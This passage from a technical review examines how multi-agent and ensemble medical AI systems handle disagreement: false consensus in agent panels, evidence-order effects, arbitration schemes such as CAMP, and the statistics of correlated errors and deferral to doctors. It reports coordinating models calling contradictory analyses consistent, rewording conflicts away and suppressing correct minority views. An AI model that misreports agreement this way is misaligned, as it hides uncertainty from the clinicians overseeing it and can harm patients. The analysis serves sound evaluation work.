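Language-model agents can discuss a question without mentioning that they contradict each other. Agents working on one question used the same sign to reach opposite conclusions about which way a bone at the base of the skull had rotated. The reviewing agent wrote that their analyses were consistent, and the final answer included the contradiction.

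The coordinating model can also remove a contradiction by rewording it. In one case, three agents chose the same answer using incompatible rules for staging lymph nodes, and the coordinating model called the differences a matter of terminology. Sometimes it just follows the majority. In another case, the radiology agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) on a scan, but two other agents called them normal, and the coordinating model kept their finding in its synthesis.

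The result is false consensus, meaning agreement that does not come from checking the evidence independently. This is a particular problem for deferral, because a rule that returns cases to a doctor when predictors disagree will not return a case if the final report is unanimous.

### How often the panels failed

To measure these failures, Zhu and colleagues built an audit system called MedAgentAudit. They tested the six panel designs on 100 questions from each of six datasets, repeating the test with four different language models, for a total of 14,400 cases. Three datasets contain text questions drawn from medical exams and research abstracts, and three contain questions about pathology or radiology images. A separate language model, Gemini 3 Flash, checked the agents' exchanges at set steps for ten kinds of failure, without altering the panels' answers.

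The team then checked the auditor on 400 steps, half of which it had flagged. Three medical experts judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and the majority view counted as correct. The experts rejected 48 of the 200 flags (24%) and found six failures among the 200 steps that the auditor had passed. For six of the ten failures, the results were:

| Failure | Cases affected | Flags the experts rejected | Failures the auditor missed |
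|---|---|---|---|
| Agents repeat initial views in discussion | 98.42% | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Synthesis or decision favours an opinion for its role label or style (authority bias) | 28.76% | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agent reports something the image or text does not show | 16.63% | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Discussion leaves a conflict unresolved | 9.33% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Synthesis or decision neglects a contradiction | 5.48% | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
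| Synthesis or decision suppresses a correct minority view | 5.11% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

False flags make most of these rates too high. If 35% of authority-bias flags were wrong throughout the study, the true rate would be about 19% instead of 29%. Missed failures make the rates too low, and 20 unflagged steps are too few to rule out many misses of a rare failure. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the four models behind the panels, so in a quarter of the cases it audited its own output.

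Despite the 98.42% figure, an agent that repeated the first opinion on the medical licensing questions was usually repeating a correct one, because three of the four models scored above 90% on their own. But repetition adds no evidence, so if three agents agree because two of them restated the first, a doctor should give their agreement little more weight than a single opinion.

The 5.48% at the bottom of the table is a share of all cases, including the many in which the agents had nothing to disagree about, so it does not mean that panels dealt properly with 95% of contradictions. The later rounds are more informative. Syntheses neglected a contradiction 3.4% of the time in the first round, 53.2% in the second and 69.8% in the third. Over the same rounds, authority bias rose from 35.3% to 63.2% and then 68.8%.

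In ColaCare, MAC and MedAgents, however, another round happens only if the agents have failed to agree. Later rounds therefore contain harder cases, which may explain some of the rise, rather than the extra discussion. Either way, among panels that reached a second synthesis, more than half of the syntheses failed to address a contradiction. A panel that needs a second round has already detected a disagreement, so this would be a natural point to return the case to a doctor.

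The panels were not clearly more accurate than one model alone. The study's results allow 144 comparisons between a panel and its own underlying model, nearly all on 100 questions each. The panel scored higher in 57, lower in 70 and the same in 17. On questions about research abstracts, GPT-5.2 alone got 77% right, while its six panels got between 67% and 72%. On the hardest exam questions, Gemini 3 Flash alone got 66%, and all six of its panels did better, scoring between 69% and 73%. On 100 questions, a difference of a few points may be due to chance. All the questions were exam-style with fixed options, and newer models may behave differently.

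### The order of the evidence

A coordinating model reads contradictory texts one after another, and the order can change its answer. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, tested this on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question came with two web pages, one supporting the correct answer and one contradicting it. Six fairly small language models answered under five conditions, with these average results:

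| What the model read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No web page | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% |

Reversing the order of the two pages changed 11.4% to 25.2% of answers, depending on the model, with an average of 18.6%. All six models did better when the correct page came first, although the difference for Qwen3.5-9B was only 2.1 points and could be due to chance.

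When the incorrect page came first, the models' average accuracy fell by 11.1 points, but their average confidence fell by only 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered yes with a probability of almost 1 when the correct page came first, and no with a probability of almost 1 when the incorrect page came first. A system that defers to a doctor only when confidence is low would have passed on both answers.

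One safeguard is to ask each question twice, once in each order, and defer to a doctor if the answer changes. The published averages are enough to estimate its effect, because each question has only two possible answers and so exactly one is right when the answer changes. By this estimate, the models were right in both orders on about 67.7% of questions and gave the same answer in both orders on 81.4%. Answers that stayed the same were therefore right about 83% of the time, compared with 77% for all answers. The safeguard would defer almost a fifth of the questions, and about one in six of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

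Han and colleagues propose a different test, in which they train a small statistical model to estimate r, the probability that an answer is both confident and wrong, from the language model's confidence and the content of the question and pages. They then rank answers by 0.5c − 0.5r, where c is the confidence, and withhold those with the lowest scores. When the incorrect page came first and the system was set to answer half the questions, this ranking gave an accuracy 10.4 points higher than ranking by confidence alone. But they trained a separate version of the small model for each arrangement of the pages. A system in use could not select the right version, because that requires knowing which page is wrong.

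The experiment used web pages rather than the opinions of other agents, and the models had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. A large model that reasons step by step may be less sensitive to order. Still, developers can run the reversal test on any coordinating model by generating one extra answer.

### CAMP's three paths

Some designs have a separate procedure for handling conflict. *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes CAMP, in which an agent called the attending physician reads the patient's hospital record and accepts or rejects each diagnosis on a list of candidates. It then chooses three specialist agents to suit the case. Each specialist votes to keep or refuse every diagnosis, or votes neutral, and supports the vote with a quotation from the record, a confidence score and a reason.

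The votes on each diagnosis determine which of three paths it takes:

- **Consensus.** If at least two specialists vote the same way and none votes the opposite way, their view stands.
- **Fallback.** If at least two are neutral, the attending agent's first judgement stands.
- **Arbitration.** If at least one votes to keep and at least one to refuse, the attending agent rereads the record, compares the specialists' quotations and reasons, and decides.

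The neutral vote separates ignorance from conflict. An addiction specialist can vote neutral on a narrowed neck artery instead of guessing.

One patient's list included mastitis, an inflammation of the breast. Two specialists voted to remove it because there were no general signs of inflammation and the imaging showed no abscess or mass. The infectious disease specialist voted to keep it because the skin was red and swollen in one area. The attending agent sided with the minority, reasoning that redness and swelling are direct signs of mastitis, while fever and abscess appear only in more advanced cases. The hospital had recorded mastitis as a diagnosis, so a majority vote would have wrongly removed it.

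Lu and colleagues tested CAMP on 2,000 records from one Boston hospital. Their main measure was the F1 score, which falls both when a system misses diagnoses and when it accepts wrong ones (100 is perfect):

| Model behind the agents | One agent | Majority vote | CAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 85.8 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 78.2 | 85.1 |
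| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | not tested | 91.3 |

CAMP beat majority voting with all three models that allow the comparison. On Gemma, a design with one agent that challenges every proposed diagnosis scored slightly higher than CAMP, at 85.6. The scores don't show how much arbitration contributed, because CAMP also chooses its specialists and lets them abstain, while the agents in the majority vote all had the same instructions. Lu and colleagues picked the mastitis case to illustrate a successful arbitration, so it doesn't show how often arbitration overrules a correct majority.

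The "attending physician" runs on the same language model as the specialists it overrules, and none of CAMP's three paths sends the case to a human. When the specialists contradict each other, the system still produces an accept or a reject, and only the voting record distinguishes it from a unanimous decision. When most specialists are neutral, the system uses a judgement that the attending agent made before consulting any of them. CAMP detects both conflict and ignorance but still passes on a result. With GPT-5.4, it got the complete list of diagnoses right for 75.65% of patients, so about one in four had at least one wrong or missing diagnosis. Lu and colleagues describe CAMP as a research prototype that would need physician oversight.

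### HetMedAgent's conflict score

In *Why Specialist Models Still Matter*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested HetMedAgent, a system that can send a case to a doctor, on 613 heart cases. The test used one model trained to interpret reports of heart ultrasound scans and another trained on electrocardiograms (ECGs). Each model writes a short finding. GPT-4o reads both findings with the patient's history and predicts whether the patient will need hospital admission within 180 days, for what cause, and for how long.

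The system calculates a conflict score δ for each specialist model from how similar its finding is in meaning to the others:

δᵢ = 1 − the average over the other models j of [1 + sim(i, j)] / 2

Here sim runs from −1 to 1, so δ runs from 0 for identical meanings to 1 for opposite ones. Each finding also receives a weight that rises with the model's confidence c and falls with its conflict score:

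wᵢ = cᵢ(1 − δᵢ) / Σ cⱼ(1 − δⱼ)

The system writes these weights next to the findings that GPT-4o reads. With only two specialist models, however, the conflict score doesn't affect the weights. Each model differs from the other by the same amount, so both have the same δ and the factor 1 − δ cancels. The weights in the heart experiment therefore depended only on confidence.

The conflict score affects whether HetMedAgent refers a case to a doctor. The system averages three numbers: 1 minus the higher of the two confidences, the mean conflict score, and a measure of how poorly the steps in GPT-4o's written reasoning fit together. If the average exceeds 0.5, it refers the case. It referred 114 of the 613 cases (18.6%).

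Conflict alone cannot trigger a referral under this rule. Suppose the two findings have opposite meanings, so δ is 1, but one specialist model is fully confident and GPT-4o's reasoning is perfectly coherent. The average is then (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.33, so the system propagates the result, even though a confident contradiction with a fluent explanation is the case a doctor most needs to see.

Another problem is that δ measures difference in meaning, so it can be high even when two reports do not conflict. For example, an ultrasound report about a leaking valve and an ECG report about heart rhythm can both be true.

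Adding the two specialist models improved GPT-4o's predictions. The average AUROC over the three tasks was 0.671 without them, 0.752 with the ultrasound model, 0.734 with the ECG model and 0.798 with both. Weighting the findings instead of treating them equally added 2.1 points. When Wang and colleagues swapped the two weights, the AUROC fell to 0.758, which shows that GPT-4o used the weights.

The referred cases were harder, as they should be, and the system's F1 score was about 1.5 times as high on the cases it kept. But the study doesn't show what doctors would have done with the referrals. The team used the known correct answers in place of doctors' decisions to test a version that adjusts its threshold after each referral.

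### GPT Fusion

*GPT Fusion* (Frederickson, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to combine the outputs of two image classifiers. One estimates only the probability of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and the other chooses among 48 skin diagnoses. GPT-5.5 receives their outputs, but not the images, and writes a single diagnosis. The developers settled part of any conflict in advance by instructing it to give more weight to the melanoma classifier when estimating melanoma risk.

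On 1,009 skin lesions, the combined system was no better at detecting melanoma than the melanoma classifier alone. Its accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 87.3% for the classifier, and both had a sensitivity of 85.2%. For skin cancer of any kind, sensitivity rose from 74.7% to 83.9%, but specificity fell from 88.0% to 82.0%. This means about 27 more cancers detected and about 43 more false alarms.

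The gain probably has little to do with resolving contradictions, because each classifier supplies information that the other lacks. Only the second looks for skin cancers other than melanoma. Flagging a lesion whenever either classifier flags it also raises sensitivity, but it produces more false alarms. Frederickson and colleagues argue that a language model can reconcile conflicting predictions in a way that averaging cannot, but their four-way comparison did not include averaging the two classifiers' predictions. GPT-5.5 also had to give one consensus diagnosis for every lesion, with no option to defer.

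### Arbitration by a model or by a doctor

Automated arbitration can overrule a majority of models when better evidence supports another answer, as it did for the patient with mastitis. It also takes no clinician time, whereas the two-flag scheme that Basu and colleagues tested on patients' messages would have sent 88% of the messages to clinicians.

The main weakness of automated arbitration is that the arbitrating model has no more information than the agents it judges. In another of CAMP's cases, a patient's record mentioned a large aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, on the left side at the front of the brain. The candidate diagnosis was an aneurysm of the left middle cerebral artery. Two specialist agents voted to keep it, and a third voted to refuse it because the record never named the artery. The attending agent accepted the diagnosis because the location and the pattern of bleeding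 fitted. The diagnosis was correct, but the agent had inferred which artery was affected, and a doctor could have checked that on the scan.

The mastitis specialists disagreed about how much the lack of fever and abscess should count. That is a question of medical knowledge, and a language model may well be able to answer it from the record. Automated arbitration therefore makes more sense for conflicts about how to interpret the findings than for conflicts about what was found. An arbitrating model can also check whether a quotation appears in the record, and CAMP's instructions already include this check. If the disputed fact is missing from the record, more reasoning will not supply it, but a doctor can examine the patient, look at the scan or order a test.

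The audit by Zhu and colleagues is a further reason for caution, because the models that wrote the syntheses often favoured a role label or passed over a contradiction. Using a different language model as the arbitrator might help, although independently built systems can share errors too. None of these studies gave the same conflicts to both an arbitrating model and doctors, so they don't show which would decide better.

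A small change to CAMP would combine the two approaches. Its specialists can vote neutral, but its arbitrator must accept or reject. If the arbitrator could also answer that the record is insufficient to decide, the system could defer those cases to a doctor and resolve the rest itself. The system could also repeat each arbitration with the opinions in reverse order and the role labels removed, and defer the case if the decision changed.

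## What happens to conflicts as more inputs are added

When two predictors contradict each other, developers can add a third and follow the majority. Deadlocks become very rare with enough predictors, but the majority can still be wrong if the predictors tend to fail on the same patients. If the system instead defers to a doctor whenever any two predictors disagree, it will defer more often as developers add predictors.

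### Why ties become rarer

Suppose n predictors each answer yes or no to the question of whether a patient has a clot. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. When n is even, a tie requires exactly half of them to be right. Any one way of dividing them into a right half and a wrong half has probability [p(1 − p)]^(n/2), and there are C(n, n/2) ways to choose the right half, so

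P(tie) = C(n, n/2) × [p(1 − p)]^(n/2)

If each predictor is right 80% of the time, two predictors tie on 32% of patients, four on 15%, ten on 2.6% and twenty on 0.2%. Adding two predictors multiplies the number of ways to tie by less than 4 and the probability of each way by 0.16, so the chance of a tie falls by more than a third each time. Ties decline much more slowly for patients so difficult that the predictors are right only half the time. Twenty predictors still tie on 18% of those patients.

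Wrong majorities become rarer too, falling from 4% with two predictors to 0.6% with ten. This is an instance of a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for an odd number of voters, n, which rules out ties. If the voters' judgements are independent and each voter has the same probability p, above one half, of being right, the chance of a correct majority rises with n and approaches 1. This happens because the share of voters who are right settles close to p as the group grows, and p is more than half. If p is below one half, a larger group is more likely to be wrong, for the same reason. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that when p is above one half, the chance of a wrong majority is at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²), which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

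The product rule shows the same effect in log-odds. Suppose each predictor gives 0.8 to the answer it favours, is right 80% of the time, and both answers are equally common. Each right predictor then moves the combined log-odds by ln 4, about 1.39, toward the truth, and each wrong one moves it the same distance away. The average movement is 0.83 toward the truth per predictor. The total therefore grows in proportion to n, while its random spread grows only with the square root of n. With an even number of these predictors, the combined probability is either exactly 50% or at least 94% for one of the answers. A system that defers only when the result falls in an undecided zone around 50% will therefore defer less often as predictors are added.

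### Definitions of conflict that reverse the trend

A more cautious system might defer unless all its predictors agree. They all agree if every one is right or every one is wrong, so

P(any disagreement) = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If yes-or-no predictors are independent and each is correct 80% of the time, the chance that at least two disagree rises from 32% with two predictors to 89% with ten and 99% with twenty, because each added predictor is another chance for one to be wrong.

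κ, which can be high even when sources agree perfectly, follows the same formula if every source assigns 0.8 to embolism and 0.2 to no embolism. Only the product of all the 0.8s and the product of all the 0.2s are free of contradiction, so κ = 1 − 0.8ⁿ − 0.2ⁿ, which reaches 0.89 for ten sources. The combined probability of embolism is then 99.9999%.

*Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) concludes that κ doesn't measure conflict between sources. Zhou, Martin and Pan (2018), in *A belief combination rule for a large number of sources*, call the part of κ that arises even between identical sources "auto-conflict" and warn that κ may approach 1 when a system combines many sources, whether or not they conflict. A limit on κ therefore has to change with the number of inputs. Suppose a developer sets the limit at 0.7 for a system with three predictors. If all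 three output 0.8, κ is 0.48, well below the limit. With six predictors that all output 0.8, κ exceeds the limit, and the system will defer the case even though the predictors agree.

Many systems use a rule between these extremes and answer only if a minimum share of the predictors agree. The table shows how often four such rules defer when each predictor is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent.

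| Predictors | Defer on a tie | Defer below 70% agreement | Defer below 90% agreement | Defer on any disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 4 | 15% | 15% | 59% | 59% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 12% | 62% | 89% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 8.7% | 79% | 99% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 0.6% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

With two predictors the four rules are identical, so a test on a two-model system can't show whether deferral will become more or less common as models are added. That depends on whether the share of predictors required to agree is above or below p. In a large group of these predictors, about 80% will give the right answer, so a 70% agreement requirement will almost always be met and a 90% requirement almost never.

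Fey (2001), in *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules*, proves that for any required share q above one half, the chance that a group reaches a correct decision tends to 1 as the group grows if p is above q, and to 0 if p is below q. (If they are equal, Fey's theorem gives the limit as 0, but the proof correctly gives one half.) The theorem applies only to large groups, and when p is just above q, the group may need to be very large. In Fey's example, 100 voters who are each right 67.3% of the time must reach a two-thirds majority. They make the correct decision 57.5% of the time, less often than one voter alone, mostly because they often make no decision.

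In practice, p also differs between patients. Some clots are obvious to nearly every model, while others are missed by most. With many predictors, a 70% rule returns the correct answer for patients on whom more than 70% of such predictors would be right, defers those in the middle, and returns a wrong answer for patients on whom more than 70% would be wrong. Adding more of the same predictors separates these groups more sharply, but patients in the last group still get wrong answers.

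### When predictors fail on the same patients

Correlated errors change these results. Suppose all the predictors give the same answer for 30% of patients, and that answer is right 80% of the time. For the other 70%, they answer independently. Each predictor is still right 80% of the time, so testing the predictors individually would not reveal the correlation.

| Predictors | Ties, independent errors | Wrong majorities, independent errors | Ties, with copying | Wrong majorities, with copying |
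|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 4% | 22% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 15% | 2.7% | 11% | 7.9% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.6% | 1.8% | 6.4% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.1% | 6.0% |

Ties still disappear as predictors are added, but the rate of wrong majorities never falls below 6%, because 30% of patients have copied answers and a copied answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. Going from two predictors to twenty removes nearly all the ties but only about a third of the wrong answers, so adding inputs can remove a tie that would have warned of an error without correcting the error.

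Stricter rules don't help with these patients, because copied answers always agree. With twenty predictors, all of them agree on 31% of patients, and about one in five of those unanimous answers is wrong. The product rule is even more overconfident because it treats each copy as independent evidence. If ten predictors each repeat the same 0.8, it gives odds of about a million to one, although the answer is wrong for one in five of these patients.

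Real predictors rarely copy each other outright, but their errors can still be correlated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this can happen to voters who never influence one another, because they have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or worked under the same conditions. Similarly, two companies may build embolism models without any contact but train them on scans that the same kind of radiologist labelled in the same way, and both models then read the same blurred image.

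Aksu proves a general version of the 6% floor. As the number of predictors grows, the chance of a wrong majority tends to the chance that shared circumstances leave each predictor more likely to be wrong than right. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) models these circumstances as a common factor that makes a question easier or harder for every model. With accuracy α and a correlation of ρ due to the common factor, the error of an unlimited number of models is

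Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, a ρ of 0.3 gives a floor of 6.2%, almost the same as in the copying example, so the floor doesn't depend on literal copying. Among twelve language models answering medical exam questions, the average error correlation was 0.55. At that level the floor would be about 13% or higher, compared with an error rate of 20% for one model.

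Small panels also lose much of their benefit when their models' errors are correlated. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) gives an example with three language models that check clinical text and are each wrong 15% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 6.1% of the time. (The review gives 5.7%, which leaves out the cases in which all three are wrong.) At a correlation of 0.6, which the review assumes for models from one family, the majority is wrong 11.4% of the time, so a hospital would pay for three models to reduce errors by about a quarter.

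### How strongly models' errors are correlated

The largest measurement, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 language models and counts how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. On one public leaderboard this happened 60% of the time, against 33% expected from random wrong choices. On another, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42% of the time, against 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that pattern holds for newer systems, replacing every model on a panel with a more accurate one will reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to detect by comparing the models' answers.

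Buying models from different vendors doesn't guarantee that they will make different errors. Two models that Kim and colleagues examined, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The team knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If the average correlation between two predictors' errors is φ, then n predictors are worth

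n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

independent ones, and no panel can be worth more than 1/φ. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, taking the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the ceiling for any number of similar models was about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the questions and its best member on 71.8%.

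All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent models would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The nine were unanimous on 319 questions and right on 90.9% of those. That is much better than the panel's overall accuracy, but independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time when unanimous. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters. Some of the errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many questions that had divided the human annotators. The gap also appeared on an easier task, where the panel was right 88.7% of the time and its best member 91.2%.

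A more recent paper on law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote often missed a correct answer that at least one model had given.

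Medical data show the same problem. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 34 language models and four fixed panels of three models on 200 text-based radiology questions. In the panels, all three members chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. If three models with the study's average accuracy of 73.5% made errors independently, they would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and would choose the same wrong option even less often. On average, the panels were less accurate than their best members.

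The dangerous errors were concentrated in a few questions. Two radiologists had labelled each wrong option by whether acting on it could seriously harm a patient. On the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a harmful option. In cases like these, a hospital could replace its panel of models with another, or double the panel's size, and probably still get a confident majority for the harmful answer.

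### The ClinEdge cases

Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven current commercial and open systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 32 cases they collected from real patients. Most cases came from orthopaedics and radiology, and nearly all included an X-ray or other image. Each case contains something that experienced doctors expected to mislead a system that relies on familiar patterns, such as a second fracture that is easy to miss or a history that contradicts the image. Each system answered every case once through its public interface. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the 224 answers against what had happened to the patients, and a panel of nineteen physicians reviewed the grades.

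Only 47 answers (21%) passed. On average, two systems received the same verdict, pass or fail, on 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. The difference looks small because systems that fail four cases in five will usually both fail anyway. The problem is clearer in the cases that every system failed. All seven failed the same 11 of the 32 cases, compared with about six expected for independent systems with the same pass rates.

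Eleven of the cases were multiple-choice, with one correct option among several plausible ones. On nine of them, most systems chose the same wrong option. A fusion model that followed the majority would have returned nine wrong answers, with no ties. Requiring at least five of the seven systems to agree would have stopped only two of these errors, because in the other seven cases at least five systems chose the same wrong option. For example, five systems recommended the same overly extensive operation for a pelvic injury, and six recommended tests for serious disease in a patient whose harmless symptoms the case description explained. No system expressed uncertainty on any case it failed.

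Sharma and colleagues warn against reading these failure rates as everyday error rates, since they chose the cases to be difficult. They also collected only one answer per system and had no doctors answer the same cases for comparison. In the multiple-choice tests, several of the wrong options were answers that systems had already given when the same kind of case had no options, which makes a shared wrong choice more likely. The 66.8% baseline doesn't separate the effect of similar models from the effect of difficult cases, because seven quite different systems could fail together on a case designed as a trap. The cause matters less for deferral, because the fusion model has no disagreement to detect either way.

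### Adding new data and adding more readers

Whether more inputs help depends largely on whether they bring new evidence. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) distinguishes juries in which each member has a separate piece of evidence from juries in which everyone has heard the same testimony. Condorcet's theorem can apply when the evidence is separate. When jurors share one body of evidence, their votes are independent only given that evidence. Dietrich and List prove that, as jurors are added, the chance of a correct majority then approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Evidence is misleading if even an ideal observer would draw the wrong conclusion from it. Adding jurors can therefore correct individual mistakes in interpreting the evidence, but not errors caused by misleading evidence.

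A panel of models that all read the same CT scan is in the same position. Suppose the scan is misleading for 10% of patients, perhaps because the patient moved, and each model reaches the ideal reader's conclusion 87.5% of the time. Each model is then right for 80% of patients (0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125). Ten of these models tie on 0.4% of patients, compared with 2.6% for ten independent predictors of the same accuracy, so the panel looks more decisive. But its majority is wrong for 10% of patients, and adding more models that read the same scan can't lower that.

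A developer now adds one laboratory model that is also right 80% of the time and whose errors are independent of the scan models' errors. If the system counts it as one vote among eleven, it changes the result only when the scan models tie, which is rare. If the system first reduces the ten scan models to one answer and compares that with the laboratory model's, the two contradict each other for 26% of patients and agree on a wrong answer for only 2%. The new kind of data has created conflicts, and they expose four fifths of the errors in the scan models' combined answer. In 18 of every 26 conflicts, however, the scan models were right, and a doctor spends time reviewing the case without changing the answer. A developer who judged the system by how rarely it sent cases to a doctor would still choose the ten scan models alone.

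Systems with many inputs should therefore group predictors by the evidence they use before combining them. Zhou and colleagues propose a rule for large numbers of sources that instead groups them by opinion and gives more weight to larger groups, assuming that at least half the sources are reliable. That assumption is reasonable when the sources have separate evidence. But if ten models read the same misleading scan and one reads the blood results, the rule would favour the scan models because there are more of them.

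Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, tested the extreme case of shared evidence. They trained 1,500 image classifiers on five kinds of medical image, in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting values of their last layer. Members of a set still disagreed on half of the breast ultrasound images with one architecture, and on 1.2% of the blood cell images with another. The team then formed groups of two, five and ten models that answered only when unanimous. Requiring unanimity generally made the answers more accurate and less dependent on which models were in the group, but it left more images for a doctor.

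On chest X-rays, however, all the models still misclassified some images in the same way, and comparing their outputs can't detect these errors, however many models are included. Disagreement between these models reveals cases where the training data left the answer unclear, but not those where it led them all to the same mistake.

Giving every language model the same reference text also makes their answers less independent, because they all draw on the same evidence. Wind and colleagues gave every model the same passages for each question, retrieved from a radiology website, and average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 76.0%. The share of questions on which all three panel members chose the same wrong option did not fall. It was 5.9% without the passages and 6.5% with them, a difference that may be due to chance with 200 questions.

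A system from Binghamton University relies more openly on agreement. According to ICT&health's *Seven-AI voting system reduces medical hallucinations* (2026), seven open-source language models consult medical databases and translate a patient's description of symptoms into standard medical terms, and the system then compares their answers by voting. In more than 10,000 experiments, at least four of the seven models supported about 77% of the outputs, and at least two supported the rest. The researchers observed no invented terms in the final results. Voting helps here because models are unlikely to invent the same nonexistent term independently. But a term can exist in a database and still be wrong for the patient, and a system that requires only two votes out of seven can accept an answer that most of its models didn't choose.

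The doctor who receives a deferred case can also add evidence that none of the models had, for example by examining the woman's legs for signs of a clot, or act as another reader by looking at the same scan again. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) is relevant when the doctor is another reader. It observes that doctors make mistakes when they are exhausted or have recently seen a similar case, while language models can change their answer when someone reorders the same facts, so their errors often have different causes. But models trained on medical writing may also have absorbed the habits of thought that mislead doctors. The paper concludes that hospitals have to measure how much their errors overlap by testing doctors and models on the same cases.

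### Patients with few tests

The number of inputs to a system also varies from patient to patient. Most of the Stanford embolism patients had no D-dimer result, for instance, so a system with many predictors may have just two usable outputs for a particular patient. It then behaves like a two-predictor system, regardless of how it performed on patients with complete data. If the predictors are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a system that defers on ties will return 32% of cases with two outputs to a doctor, and 0.2% of cases with twenty.

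A system that requires unanimity has the opposite pattern and returns 99% of patients with twenty results to a doctor. These may be the patients who most need a quick answer, because doctors tend to order more tests for people who are very ill or whose first results were unclear. Either rule can therefore defer some groups of patients much more often than others, and an average deferral rate won't show this. A developer can reduce the difference by setting a separate agreement threshold for each number of results, but then needs enough test patients with each number of results to measure how often the system is wrong at each threshold.

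## Whether disagreement between models signals an error

Returning conflicting cases to a doctor helps only if the combined result is wrong more often when the predictors conflict than when they agree. Tests of conflict detection don't always measure this. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026), for example, tests whether a program can find contradictions between a written report and an image classifier's scores. It counts a detected contradiction as a success even if the report was right and the classifier was wrong.

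### Counting caught errors and needless deferrals

Two numbers describe how well deferral on conflict works: the share of wrong results that the system would withhold, and the share of deferrals that are needless because the withheld result was right. Both can be calculated from a table that sorts test cases by whether the predictors agreed and whether the result was right.

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) report the counts for 2,919 head CT scans. They used a commercial program to look for bleeding inside the skull and checked its answers with five other networks they had trained for the same task.

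| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agree with it | 1,479 | 138 | 1,617 |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 1,302 |
| Total | 2,327 | 592 | 2,919 |

Deferring every scan on which at least one of the six models disagreed would mean deferring 1,302 scans, or 45% of the total. This would catch 454 of the program's 592 errors (77%), but the other 848 deferrals (65%) would be needless. Deferring the same number of scans at random would catch about 45% of the errors, so disagreement is a useful signal here. The program was wrong on 35% of scans with a disagreement and 9% of those without. The 138 errors that all six models shared mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that resembled bleeding.

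These figures depend on how many patients have a bleed. In the test set 45% did, compared with an average of 16.7% at the team's hospital. The table can be recalculated for other rates from the published counts, assuming that the networks would perform as they did in the test set both on patients with a bleed and on patients without one. At 16.7%, deferral would still catch 74% of errors, but 84% of deferrals would be needless. At 5%, which is closer to the rate among the hospital's outpatients, it would catch 70% of errors, and 92% of deferrals would be needless.

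Fang and colleagues recommend a stricter rule. It sends a positive result for closer review if at least three of the five networks disagree with it, and a negative result only if all five do. Even with this rule, they found that reviewing negative results was not worthwhile at a prevalence of 5%, where needless reviews came to 1.4% and the relative gain in accuracy was 0.41%. They assumed that the radiologist always gets a reviewed case right.

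### GPT-4 and Claude on chest X-rays

In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*, Siam, Faruk and colleagues (2025) gave 234 chest X-ray studies to GPT-4 and Claude and scored one yes-or-no answer per study. GPT-4 was right on 62.8% and Claude on 76.9%. Their system accepts an answer when the two models agree and otherwise flags the study for manual review. The models agreed on 170 studies (72.6%), and 132 of those answers (77.6%) were right.

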